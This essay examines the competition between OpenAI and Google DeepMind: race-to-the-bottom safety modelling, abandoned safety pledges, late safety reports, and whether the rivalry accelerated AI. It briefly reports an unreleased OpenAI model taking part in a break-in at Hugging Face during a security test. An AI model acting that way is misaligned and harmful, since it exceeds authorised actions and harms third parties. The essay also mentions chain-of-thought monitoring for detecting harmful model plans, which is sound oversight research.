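Neon's strength in software engineering is evidence against the theory that Google had given up on programming agents. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) reported that Google also opened Genie 4, which generates interactive worlds, to developers that month. Google appears to be pursuing both programming agents and interactive worlds.

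Leads have become short partly because releases are so frequent. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models from four companies between January and 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Twelve came out in the last six weeks of that period, or two a week, up from fewer than one a week before then. The count includes small, cheap models as well as flagships, so it is a better measure of how busy the companies were than of how fast AI improved.

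ChatGPT remained the most popular chatbot. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September, and Alphabet reported a billion monthly users for the Gemini app in October. In early December Anthropic still had the highest-ranked public model, with OpenAI second and Google third.

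## Safety promises under competition

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI and DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, each had an idea of how to prevent recklessness as the race to AGI neared its end. OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first. Hassabis hoped to slow down when AGI was near so that scientists could study what he had built. OpenAI has never publicly invoked its promise, and the slowdown Hassabis hoped for has not happened. Both laboratories have since adopted detailed safety rules, but each allows itself to relax them if a competitor is less careful.

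### When competition becomes a race

Competition becomes a race only when it makes a laboratory hurry or take less care. OpenAI is competing if it matches a Google price cut without shortening its tests, but it is racing if it skips a month of testing because Google is about to launch. Altman's hurry to release ChatGPT before Anthropic had a chatbot counts as racing under this definition, whether or not OpenAI also took less care.

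*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how a race to develop AI can affect safety. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper three months before Google bought DeepMind.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

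A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers another team's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The number *µ* sets how much skill matters. If *µ* is 1, the best possible team taking every precaution only ties with the worst possible team taking none. If *µ* is 10, a team gains little by being careless.

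In an example with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams start at complete safety, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, a gain worth 0.01. This also creates a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams lower their safety.

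As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At *s* = 0.5, a further cut of 0.01 gains a team 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and costs it 0.005, so both stop there. The chance of disaster is now 50%. Neither team has gained any advantage over the other, and the average result for each has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities settle at

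*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
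| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk, and so does making skill matter more. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

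Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader's level of safety then depends on the size of its lead, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. If *e* is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it and still have some chance of success.

### How well the model fits DeepMind and OpenAI

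Musk's emails about Hassabis suggest an *e* close to 1, at least for Musk. The laboratories also know a good deal about one another's progress. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 effectively didn't know even their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Since then, scaling laws have helped laboratories predict how their own models will improve, and public rankings show how close their competitors are. In late 2026 first place changed hands within weeks, and leads that narrow are dangerous in the model.

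The assumption of a single winner fits less well. It may hold for AGI, but being first did not win OpenAI the chatbot market permanently. Teams other than the winner can also cause harm. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a security test.

Safety can also make a product better. A reader in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, suggested adding a government regulator and objected that teams need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. Training on human preferences, for example, made OpenAI's models both less harmful and more useful. But customers may not reward protection against rare catastrophes, because they may never notice that protection.

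In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then working with OpenAI, argued that regulation, liability and customers can all give companies reason to be careful. They also argued that companies can escape a race by building trust and sharing the benefits. A year earlier, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned that talk of an AI race could help start one.

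The model also counts any safe AI as a success, whoever owns it. It therefore leaves out the reason OpenAI was founded, which was the fear that Google might misuse an AGI that worked perfectly. The model is useful for seeing which changes make a race more dangerous, but the 50% in the example is not a forecast.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

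The promise was a sensible remedy for the problem in the model. If OpenAI would help a careful competitor to win, its *e* towards the competitor is close to 0, and OpenAI has no reason to cut safety to beat that competitor. But the promise eases the pressure on other laboratories only if they believe it.

OpenAI did not say who would decide whether the trigger had been met. Its own leaders would have to estimate a competitor's chances and judge its values, although they would lose the most by deciding that it had been met. Suppose they give Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI a 65% chance. Anthropic passes the two-year test, but OpenAI's leaders could reply that it is not ahead. The clause also works poorly when three laboratories are about equally close to AGI, because it is unclear which one the others should help.

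In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited its charter clause on giving up the AGI race to a safety-focused competitor as one reason to trust its incentives. Another was its cap on investors' returns, which it removed in 2025. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay arguing that Anthropic was the kind of project OpenAI had in mind, so OpenAI should give up the race. OpenAI has not done so, and there is no public record of it ever using the clause.

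Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left out the Charter's promise to step aside. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods of working with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That is probably right in practice, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Altman also promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but he did not explain why he had omitted the Charter's clause.

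### Hassabis's plan to slow down

Hassabis described his plan to the mathematician Hannah Fry on DeepMind's podcast in 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release. He thought it might be best to stop improving AI's performance for a while when it came close to AGI. Researchers could then examine the system in detail and perhaps prove mathematically what it could and could not do. He wanted the world's best scientists and mathematicians to help.

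Hassabis described this hope in interviews but gave no trigger or deadline, and Google never promised to act on it. It also suited a laboratory that expected to be well ahead. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. He said he thought so, but that it would need international cooperation, because a single company or even the whole West would achieve little by stopping alone.

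A leading laboratory that paused on its own would give its researchers time to study their system, even if its competitors kept going. But it would probably lose its lead, and with it much of its influence over how AGI is built.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro report

Google and OpenAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain how, if at all, outside bodies such as governments took part in testing.

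Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Within days it gave all its free users access, saying it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) drew wider attention to the missing report six days later.

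Google published a short document 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. According to TIME, details of specific tests followed on 28 April, 34 days after the release. The tests showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. A longer report came out in late June.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), signed by 60 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and asked Google to count any publicly available model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and name its outside testers. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. The company had given the institute the model only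 after the release.

It is debatable whether Google broke the letter of its promise. The passages that the lawmakers quoted set no deadline for a report, and the words "if at all" allowed Google to skip government testing. But the public could not check Google's assurances, and hundreds of millions of people already had access to the model even though Google called it experimental.

OpenAI did much the same. It released Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web searches, in February 2025 and published a safety report 22 days later. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it argued was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

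Google was far more thorough with Gemini 4 Argon in 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* includes sections on independent testing. It runs to 217 pages, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He welcomed the length but complained that many scores were hard to interpret, and that Google switched between older models so that Argon always won the comparison.

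### What the frameworks allow when a competitor is less careful

OpenAI and Google DeepMind now publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR, an independent AI evaluator, counts twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first in September 2023.

Suppose that OpenAI and another company each have a model that can help a beginner make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 out of 100 dangerous requests, while the other company's stop 60. Someone who wants help can use the other model, so OpenAI's extra protection reduces the risk less than it would if both companies had strong safeguards.

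OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards in this situation. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- OpenAI must announce it publicly.
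- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to show this.

In the example, OpenAI could drop from 99 to perhaps 61, but not to 60. The third condition keeps it from becoming the least careful company, though the least careful company still sets the minimum. OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they make the more routine judgement of whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement.

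Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes competitors' weaker safeguards into account in its ordinary risk assessment. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, Google DeepMind considers the risk added by releasing its own model "likely low". The framework does not require the company to announce when it relies on this argument or to stay safer than those competitors. The company can also accept weaker security for a model's weights if it matches what others use for similar models.

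Google DeepMind does not list competitors' safeguards among its reasons for allowing the release of models that speed up AI research. It recommends exceptional security for a model that could fully automate this research, but says the whole field has to adopt such security.

OpenAI's rule is stricter as written. The reasoning behind both rules is sound if the other model is equally capable and just as easy to get. But if several companies use this reasoning, each can cite the others as justification, and dangerous users gain more models to try. The result would resemble the step-by-step safety cuts in the race model.

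Both frameworks also depend heavily on the companies' own judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, found OpenAI's 2025 version better organised than the old one but not "much of a commitment", because the framework rarely specifies how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of Google's framework, similarly criticised the company's limited outside accountability.

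In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Cooperation between competitors

OpenAI and DeepMind researchers collaborated on safety again after the 2017 paper on human preferences. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, urged developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning, which can reveal that the model is planning something harmful. Shane Legg and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper with others.

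In May 2023, Hassabis and Altman signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research and practices. The companies also borrow from one another's safety rules. OpenAI's safety framework credits Meta with some of its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and says its reporting system parallels Anthropic's.

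Neither man gave up anything by signing the statement, since it did not require anyone to slow down. Delaying a model is better evidence of concern for safety because a company can lose customers by doing so. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 Google limited Argon to selected users because of the risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic had restricted a powerful model that April, which may have made Google's decision easier. According to Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Pichai and Amodei had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House the day before Google limited Argon, promising to oversee the risks of their own systems.

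OpenAI paused some training that summer after finding that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Its framework requires it to halt development of any model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. This is the clearest case of either laboratory slowing down under competition, though it came after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI said the break-in was not the only reason for the pause.

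OpenAI later proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new level of capability. RBC-Ukraine reported that one aim was to keep careful companies from being at a commercial disadvantage. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company also asked for international standards to solve "collective action problems", in which each company would prefer everyone to be careful but loses by being careful alone. Common rules would help, but they could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Business Today also reported accusations that the leading laboratories were using safety to control the market.

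### Rivalry or commerce?

If each company had the same customers and investors but no serious competitor, it would still want to release models early, because a month's delay costs a month's income. But it would not risk losing users to a rival during that month. Competition is therefore a likely reason for Google's hurry with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and perhaps for giving the model to the British institute only after release.

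Competition explains Google's late report less well. If Google had already run the tests, as Doshi said, writing up the results would hardly have delayed the launch. A company without competitors might also neglect a report that brought in no money. Competition is also a weaker explanation for OpenAI's decision not to write a report for GPT-4.1.

Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business. Here too, commerce seems a better explanation than competition, though competition played an indirect part, since OpenAI had turned to investors largely to keep up with Google.

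The promise to stop and assist was vulnerable to both pressures. OpenAI made it as a nonprofit with no shareholders. By 2026, keeping it would have meant telling investors who had put in more than $100 billion that OpenAI was going to help Anthropic or Google. That would have been difficult even if the companies had been on friendly terms.

Rivalry is the reason for the rules on less careful competitors, since a company without competitors would not need them. It also did the most damage to Hassabis's plan. Even without rivals, commercial pressure might have led Google to refuse a pause, but Hassabis could have asked for time without also having to persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments.

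## Whether the rivalry brought powerful AI sooner

The rivalry between OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably brought capable chatbots to the public a year or more earlier. The evidence that it sped up the underlying technology is weaker, especially for the years just after ChatGPT. Competition made it harder for both companies to slow down, but whether it brought any breakthrough forward depends on what other people would have done without it.

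### What the histories claim

The main books about this period disagree about whether anyone could have avoided the race. Mallaby leans towards thinking that nobody could, writing in *The Infinity Machine* that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". He also writes, perhaps reporting Hassabis's view, that competition with China made it almost impossible to restrain competition inside the United States. Yet China had very little to do with how OpenAI began, as Altman's first email to Musk named only Google.

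Karen Hao takes nearly the opposite view in *Empire of AI* (2025). She argues that OpenAI's leaders chose to rely on ever larger models, others then copied them, and AI could have developed differently. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, puts more weight on his talent for raising money and making deals. In Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), as VandeHei summarises it, Hassabis doubted that scaling would work and then had to move fast in a race he had not wanted. Cade Metz published *Genius Makers* in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so his account of the early contest for researchers is usefully free of hindsight about who would win.

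Olson's argument in *Supremacy* is about control more than speed. She told Hendrix she would have called the book *Governance* if anyone would buy a book with that title. She thinks both founders needed so much money that large companies were perhaps always going to absorb their projects. The technology writer Wendy Grossman summarized the story as "they fought the money, and the money won". That could be true even if AI would have arrived just as soon without the two founders. According to NBR's *The two men who created artificial intelligence*, Olson finished her text in March 2024, too early to cover Google's recovery or OpenAI's restructuring.

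Each author had better access to one side. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, and also interviewed his competitors and his estranged co-founder, Suleyman, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The council employs Mallaby, so its praise is weak evidence of the book's quality. Reviewers for the Indian news site The Wire wrote that he interviewed more than a hundred people. They praised the book but thought that his admiration for Hassabis "sometimes tips into advocacy", and that he treated Altman and Suleyman less fairly. Hagey had long conversations with Altman. Hao relied on current and former OpenAI employees, because the company did not cooperate with her.

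These differences show up in the accounts of why DeepMind sold itself to Google. Mallaby stresses that Hassabis wanted computers and was tired of fundraising. Olson told Keen On America that DeepMind was struggling to keep its engineers because big companies were offering them two or three times their pay. She says Facebook bid $800 million and the deal failed because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept an independent ethics board. In Mallaby's version, Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down for not caring enough about AGI. Olson also says Google's promised ethics board never happened, while Mallaby describes its one meeting.

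All of these motives could have played a part, and Olson may have meant that no board with real power ever existed. But the books are more reliable on what happened than on why. They are even less reliable on what would have happened otherwise, because their interviewees experienced only what did happen.

The claim that the rivalry sped up AI combines four smaller claims:

1. DeepMind's lead caused Altman and Musk to found OpenAI.
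2. OpenAI made large language models arrive sooner.
3. ChatGPT made Google hurry.
4. Google's hurry raised spending and sped up progress across the field.

These claims don't all have to be true for the rivalry to have brought powerful AI sooner. If OpenAI made language models arrive sooner, it sped up AI even if Google's reaction made no difference.

### OpenAI without DeepMind

There is strong evidence that fear of Google led to the founding of OpenAI. Altman and Musk put their reasons in writing in 2015, years before a lawsuit could have given either of them a motive to distort those reasons. Musk also knew more than most outsiders about DeepMind, which Google had bought. Olson told Hendrix that Musk had seen some of DeepMind's work as an investor.

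DeepMind mattered more to Musk than to Altman. Even if Google had never bought DeepMind, it would still have had Google Brain, Geoffrey Hinton and more chips than anyone else, which was enough to worry Altman. Altman had also published his fears about superhuman AI before he proposed the laboratory, so he might well still have started something similar, perhaps a few years later. But if Musk had not been alarmed, the laboratory would have had less money and attention, and Sutskever might not have left Google to join it.

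Much also depends on what would have happened to DeepMind if Google had not bought it. If Facebook had bought it, Musk would probably have worried about Zuckerberg rather than Page, and the argument for a counterweight would still have applied. But Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself, with Tesla stock. If he had succeeded, he would have owned the leading laboratory and had little reason to pay for a second one. Google's purchase therefore strongly influenced when OpenAI began and who paid for it, but it is less certain that the purchase was necessary for such a laboratory to exist.

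### Language models without OpenAI

OpenAI paid for an experiment when nobody knew how it would turn out. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists what each generation of models made possible, from GPT-2's coherent paragraphs to GPT-4's ability to use step-by-step written reasoning well.

Pachocki tracks this progress with the model's average loss on text that it has not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. If the losses use natural logarithms, 0.99 is equivalent to always giving the correct token a probability of 37%, 0.91 to 40%, and 0.8 to 45%. Models below 0.8 have brought major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity, even though these gains look small. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at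 those levels.

This uncertainty is a good reason to credit OpenAI, because somebody had to spend the money before anyone knew the answer. Having more people was not enough. According to Grossman's review, Olson reports that Satya Nadella was furious to find that Microsoft's 5,000 AI employees lagged behind OpenAI, which had fewer than 200 people.

Other laboratories were also developing language models, however. Google introduced Meena, a chatbot that it later developed into LaMDA, in January 2020, four months before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Google announced LaMDA 12 months after the GPT-3 paper, and DeepMind published Gopher 19 months after the paper. Judging by when each laboratory announced its work, OpenAI led its nearest competitors by about 12 to 19 months.

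The delay without OpenAI could have been longer than that, because Google's and DeepMind's researchers could read the GPT-3 paper while they worked, and Huxiu's account suggests that it persuaded DeepMind to aim for a much bigger model. The delay could also have been shorter, because laboratories often finish a model months before they announce it, and Sutskever and Alec Radford would still have been working somewhere, Sutskever probably at Google, which had far more chips. A reasonable guess is that models like GPT-3 would have arrived one to two years later. The public might have had to wait longer, since Google kept its chatbots to itself while OpenAI sold access to anyone it approved.

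### Google without ChatGPT

When ChatGPT came out, Google had kept LaMDA from general release for 18 months. Less than four months later it opened Bard to the public, and the month after that it merged its two AI laboratories. This timing is about the strongest evidence one could expect that ChatGPT made Google hurry.

Without ChatGPT, some other company would probably have released a chatbot as popular within a year or two. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA, had left Google to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Neither Character.AI nor Meta's BlenderBot 3 had caused a "code red" at Google, so it evidently took a very popular chatbot to alarm Google's management. ChatGPT had 30 million users within two months, according to NBR. The company most likely to match that was Anthropic, which had already trained Claude, but its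 founders came from OpenAI.

Google hurried its products most obviously, and its research less. With Bard, Google released technology it already had. Gemini was a new research effort, but Google would probably have combined its duplicate language-model projects eventually, just to save chips.

### Spending and progress after ChatGPT

Spending rose. For 2025, Microsoft committed $80 billion to data centres and Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion, NBR reported. The world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). That means it doubled roughly every five months.

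Google's hurry is only one explanation for this. ChatGPT had also shown that tens of millions of people wanted a chatbot, and that alone would have attracted investors. If Google had done nothing in 2023, Microsoft would still have wanted to sell OpenAI's models, and start-ups would still have raised money to copy them.

Faster progress is harder to find in the first years after ChatGPT. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so Google's response to ChatGPT can't have sped up that model. On Pachocki's measure, OpenAI's models then barely improved for almost three years. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from what it did after the initial training on text, especially teaching models to reason.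 The scores are not perfectly comparable, partly because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens.

Broader measures show a later acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT's release. The best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities rose 90% faster after that date than before. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can handle sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch associates both changes with reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it tested.

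A gap of 17 months doesn't rule out the race as a cause, since companies need time to build data centres and run experiments. But OpenAI's own research explains the timing at least as well. Pachocki writes that GPT-4's skill at written reasoning motivated the work on reasoning models, and OpenAI had GPT-4 before Google started to hurry. OpenAI's existence may therefore have mattered more to the acceleration of 2024 than Google's reaction to OpenAI did.

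Progress has since sped up again for a new reason. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the change to AI systems doing AI research, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI brought language models forward by a year, it may also have brought this feedback forward, though it did not create it.

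### Chips, algorithms and other laboratories

Much of what made language models possible had nothing to do with either lab. The blog Second Thoughts compares the AI boom to the early World Wide Web, which spread quickly because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. Before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved to computers. The blog calls this an "overhang", meaning built-up potential that someone can use all at once.

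An overhang shortens the delay caused by a late start. Suppose that AI advances one step a year, and that without OpenAI nobody would have begun training large language models until two years later. By then chips would be cheaper and more text would be available, so AI would advance two steps a year. It would start two steps behind the original schedule and gain one step a year, catching up after two more years. In this invented example, the rivalry brought forward the AI developed in those four years, but not the more powerful AI that came afterwards.

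The example works only as long as spare chips are available. Video games explain the 100 million chips a year before ChatGPT, but not a 1,000-fold increase in AI computing capacity. Most of the newer chips exist because AI companies ordered them, so without the boom a latecomer would have run out of spare capacity fairly soon. Cheaper computing is a good explanation of why someone would have built something like GPT-3 by the early 2020s, but a weaker explanation of the systems of 2026.

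Better algorithms are another possible explanation, besides the race, for how soon powerful AI arrived. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of OpenAI's scaling law, so he is unlikely to underrate the importance of scale. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. That limit is about 300 times the number of operations used to train GPT-3.

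If ideas mattered more than the size of training runs, some of the money that companies spent trying to outdo one another bought less progress than it seems to have. Many of the important ideas also came from outside the rivalry, including the transformer and the 2012 image recognition work by Hinton's group.

But researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

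software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With ten times the compute for experiments and the same labour, whether human or AI, software improves 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45). Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI researchers too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration, and that they were responsible for less than half of it after accounting for extra compute for experiments. If he is right, a race that increases spending on chips also speeds up algorithmic progress, even when the final training runs stay fairly small.

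Rivalry can also slow algorithmic progress. After 2022 both OpenAI and Google published less about their best methods, so each had to rediscover some of what the other already knew. Nobody has measured how much time this duplication took. It probably offset only part of the gain from extra spending, because people and ideas kept moving between the companies.

Without OpenAI, Anthropic could not have supplied the same competition, even though it is the strongest candidate among other companies now. Second Thoughts calls its race with OpenAI the most pivotal one, and Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). But Anthropic's founders learned to build large language models at OpenAI, and left partly because they distrusted Altman. VandeHei's summary of Roose says that Dario Amodei believes he must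 reach powerful AI before "the reckless do", and that it is unclear whether this means China or Altman.

Meta is more independent, since it had its own laboratory and enough money to bid for DeepMind. But money and chips alone were not enough there either. In spring 2026, Second Thoughts wrote that Meta had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model, and blamed dysfunction and leadership changes.

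Chinese laboratories depend on American work for part of their progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are about seven months behind American laboratories, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The second figure starts from computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories close roughly half of that gap by training on the outputs of American models, copying proven methods and buying training data once it gets cheaper.

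These figures are rough and describe only 2026, but they suggest that slowing the leader also slows the followers. China would probably have developed language models anyway, but not necessarily as soon.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model over safety concerns, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay will last at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published that December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how advanced AI might develop, gave a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length.

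The estimate is plausible for what it covers, since OpenAI and Google will go on training while Anthropic waits, and Anthropic itself will continue with smaller experiments. It may seem to show that no single laboratory affects the pace much. Employees of the leading laboratories made a related point in a July 2026 open letter, writing that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down by itself. The signers included Amodei, Kaplan and some of OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz discusses the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

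But the estimate can't show what would have happened if nobody had founded OpenAI. A company that pauses for six weeks keeps its researchers, investors and knowledge, and its competitors keep what they have learned from it. Without OpenAI, there would have been no GPT-3 paper for DeepMind to react to, no $13 billion from Microsoft, no ChatGPT and probably no Anthropic.

There are also more competitors now. In 2026 several companies have nearly equal models, so if one stops, the others can make up for it. In 2019 OpenAI was almost alone in spending heavily on the idea that predicting text would lead to general intelligence. Removing OpenAI could have delayed that unpopular idea much more than a pause by one company would today, when several agree on the method. The forecasters' estimate is therefore better evidence about the effect of one laboratory pausing today than about the effect of OpenAI's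 founding in 2015.

### What happened to DeepMind's science

The rivalry could have changed what companies built even if it hardly changed when powerful AI arrived. General models would probably have come anyway, because improving one model that can do many jobs costs less than maintaining a hundred separate ones. The choice of a free chatbot as the main product owes much more to OpenAI. Google had been building chatbots since at least 2020 but had little commercial reason to release one.

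DeepMind's priorities changed as well. After the 2023 merger, Legg told Olson, "Instead of becoming a bit more independent, we became integral to Google itself." NBR quotes the remark in its review.

DeepMind might have come under pressure to be useful to Google even without OpenAI. Olson told Keen On America that Larry Page had trusted Hassabis and let DeepMind work largely as it liked, and that Hassabis lost that protection when Page stepped down as chief executive. Page stepped down in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

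The clearest sign of the change is the breakup of the AlphaFold team, which the Financial Times reported in July 2026. Google DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work over the previous year, and almost a quarter of them had left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some of those who stayed went to projects built around Gemini. Others were working on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, or had moved to Isomorphic Labs.

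The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* interpreted the break-up as a turn away from "deep-science bets" and towards an "AI scientist" that runs on Gemini. This fairly describes where many of the people went. But the article said the Nobel Prize was less than a year old, when it was 21 months old, which makes the break-up look more sudden than it was. A DeepMind spokesperson said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

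The biologists Scientific American interviewed were not upset. John Moult, who co-founded the protein-prediction contest that AlphaFold won, said that DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and had succeeded. Debora Marks of Harvard, whose group's earlier work helped make AlphaFold possible, said she would have done the same. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" she asked. DeepMind has kept its database and prediction server open, and independent groups have built their own versions of AlphaFold 3. Moult doubted that the break-up would slow that work.

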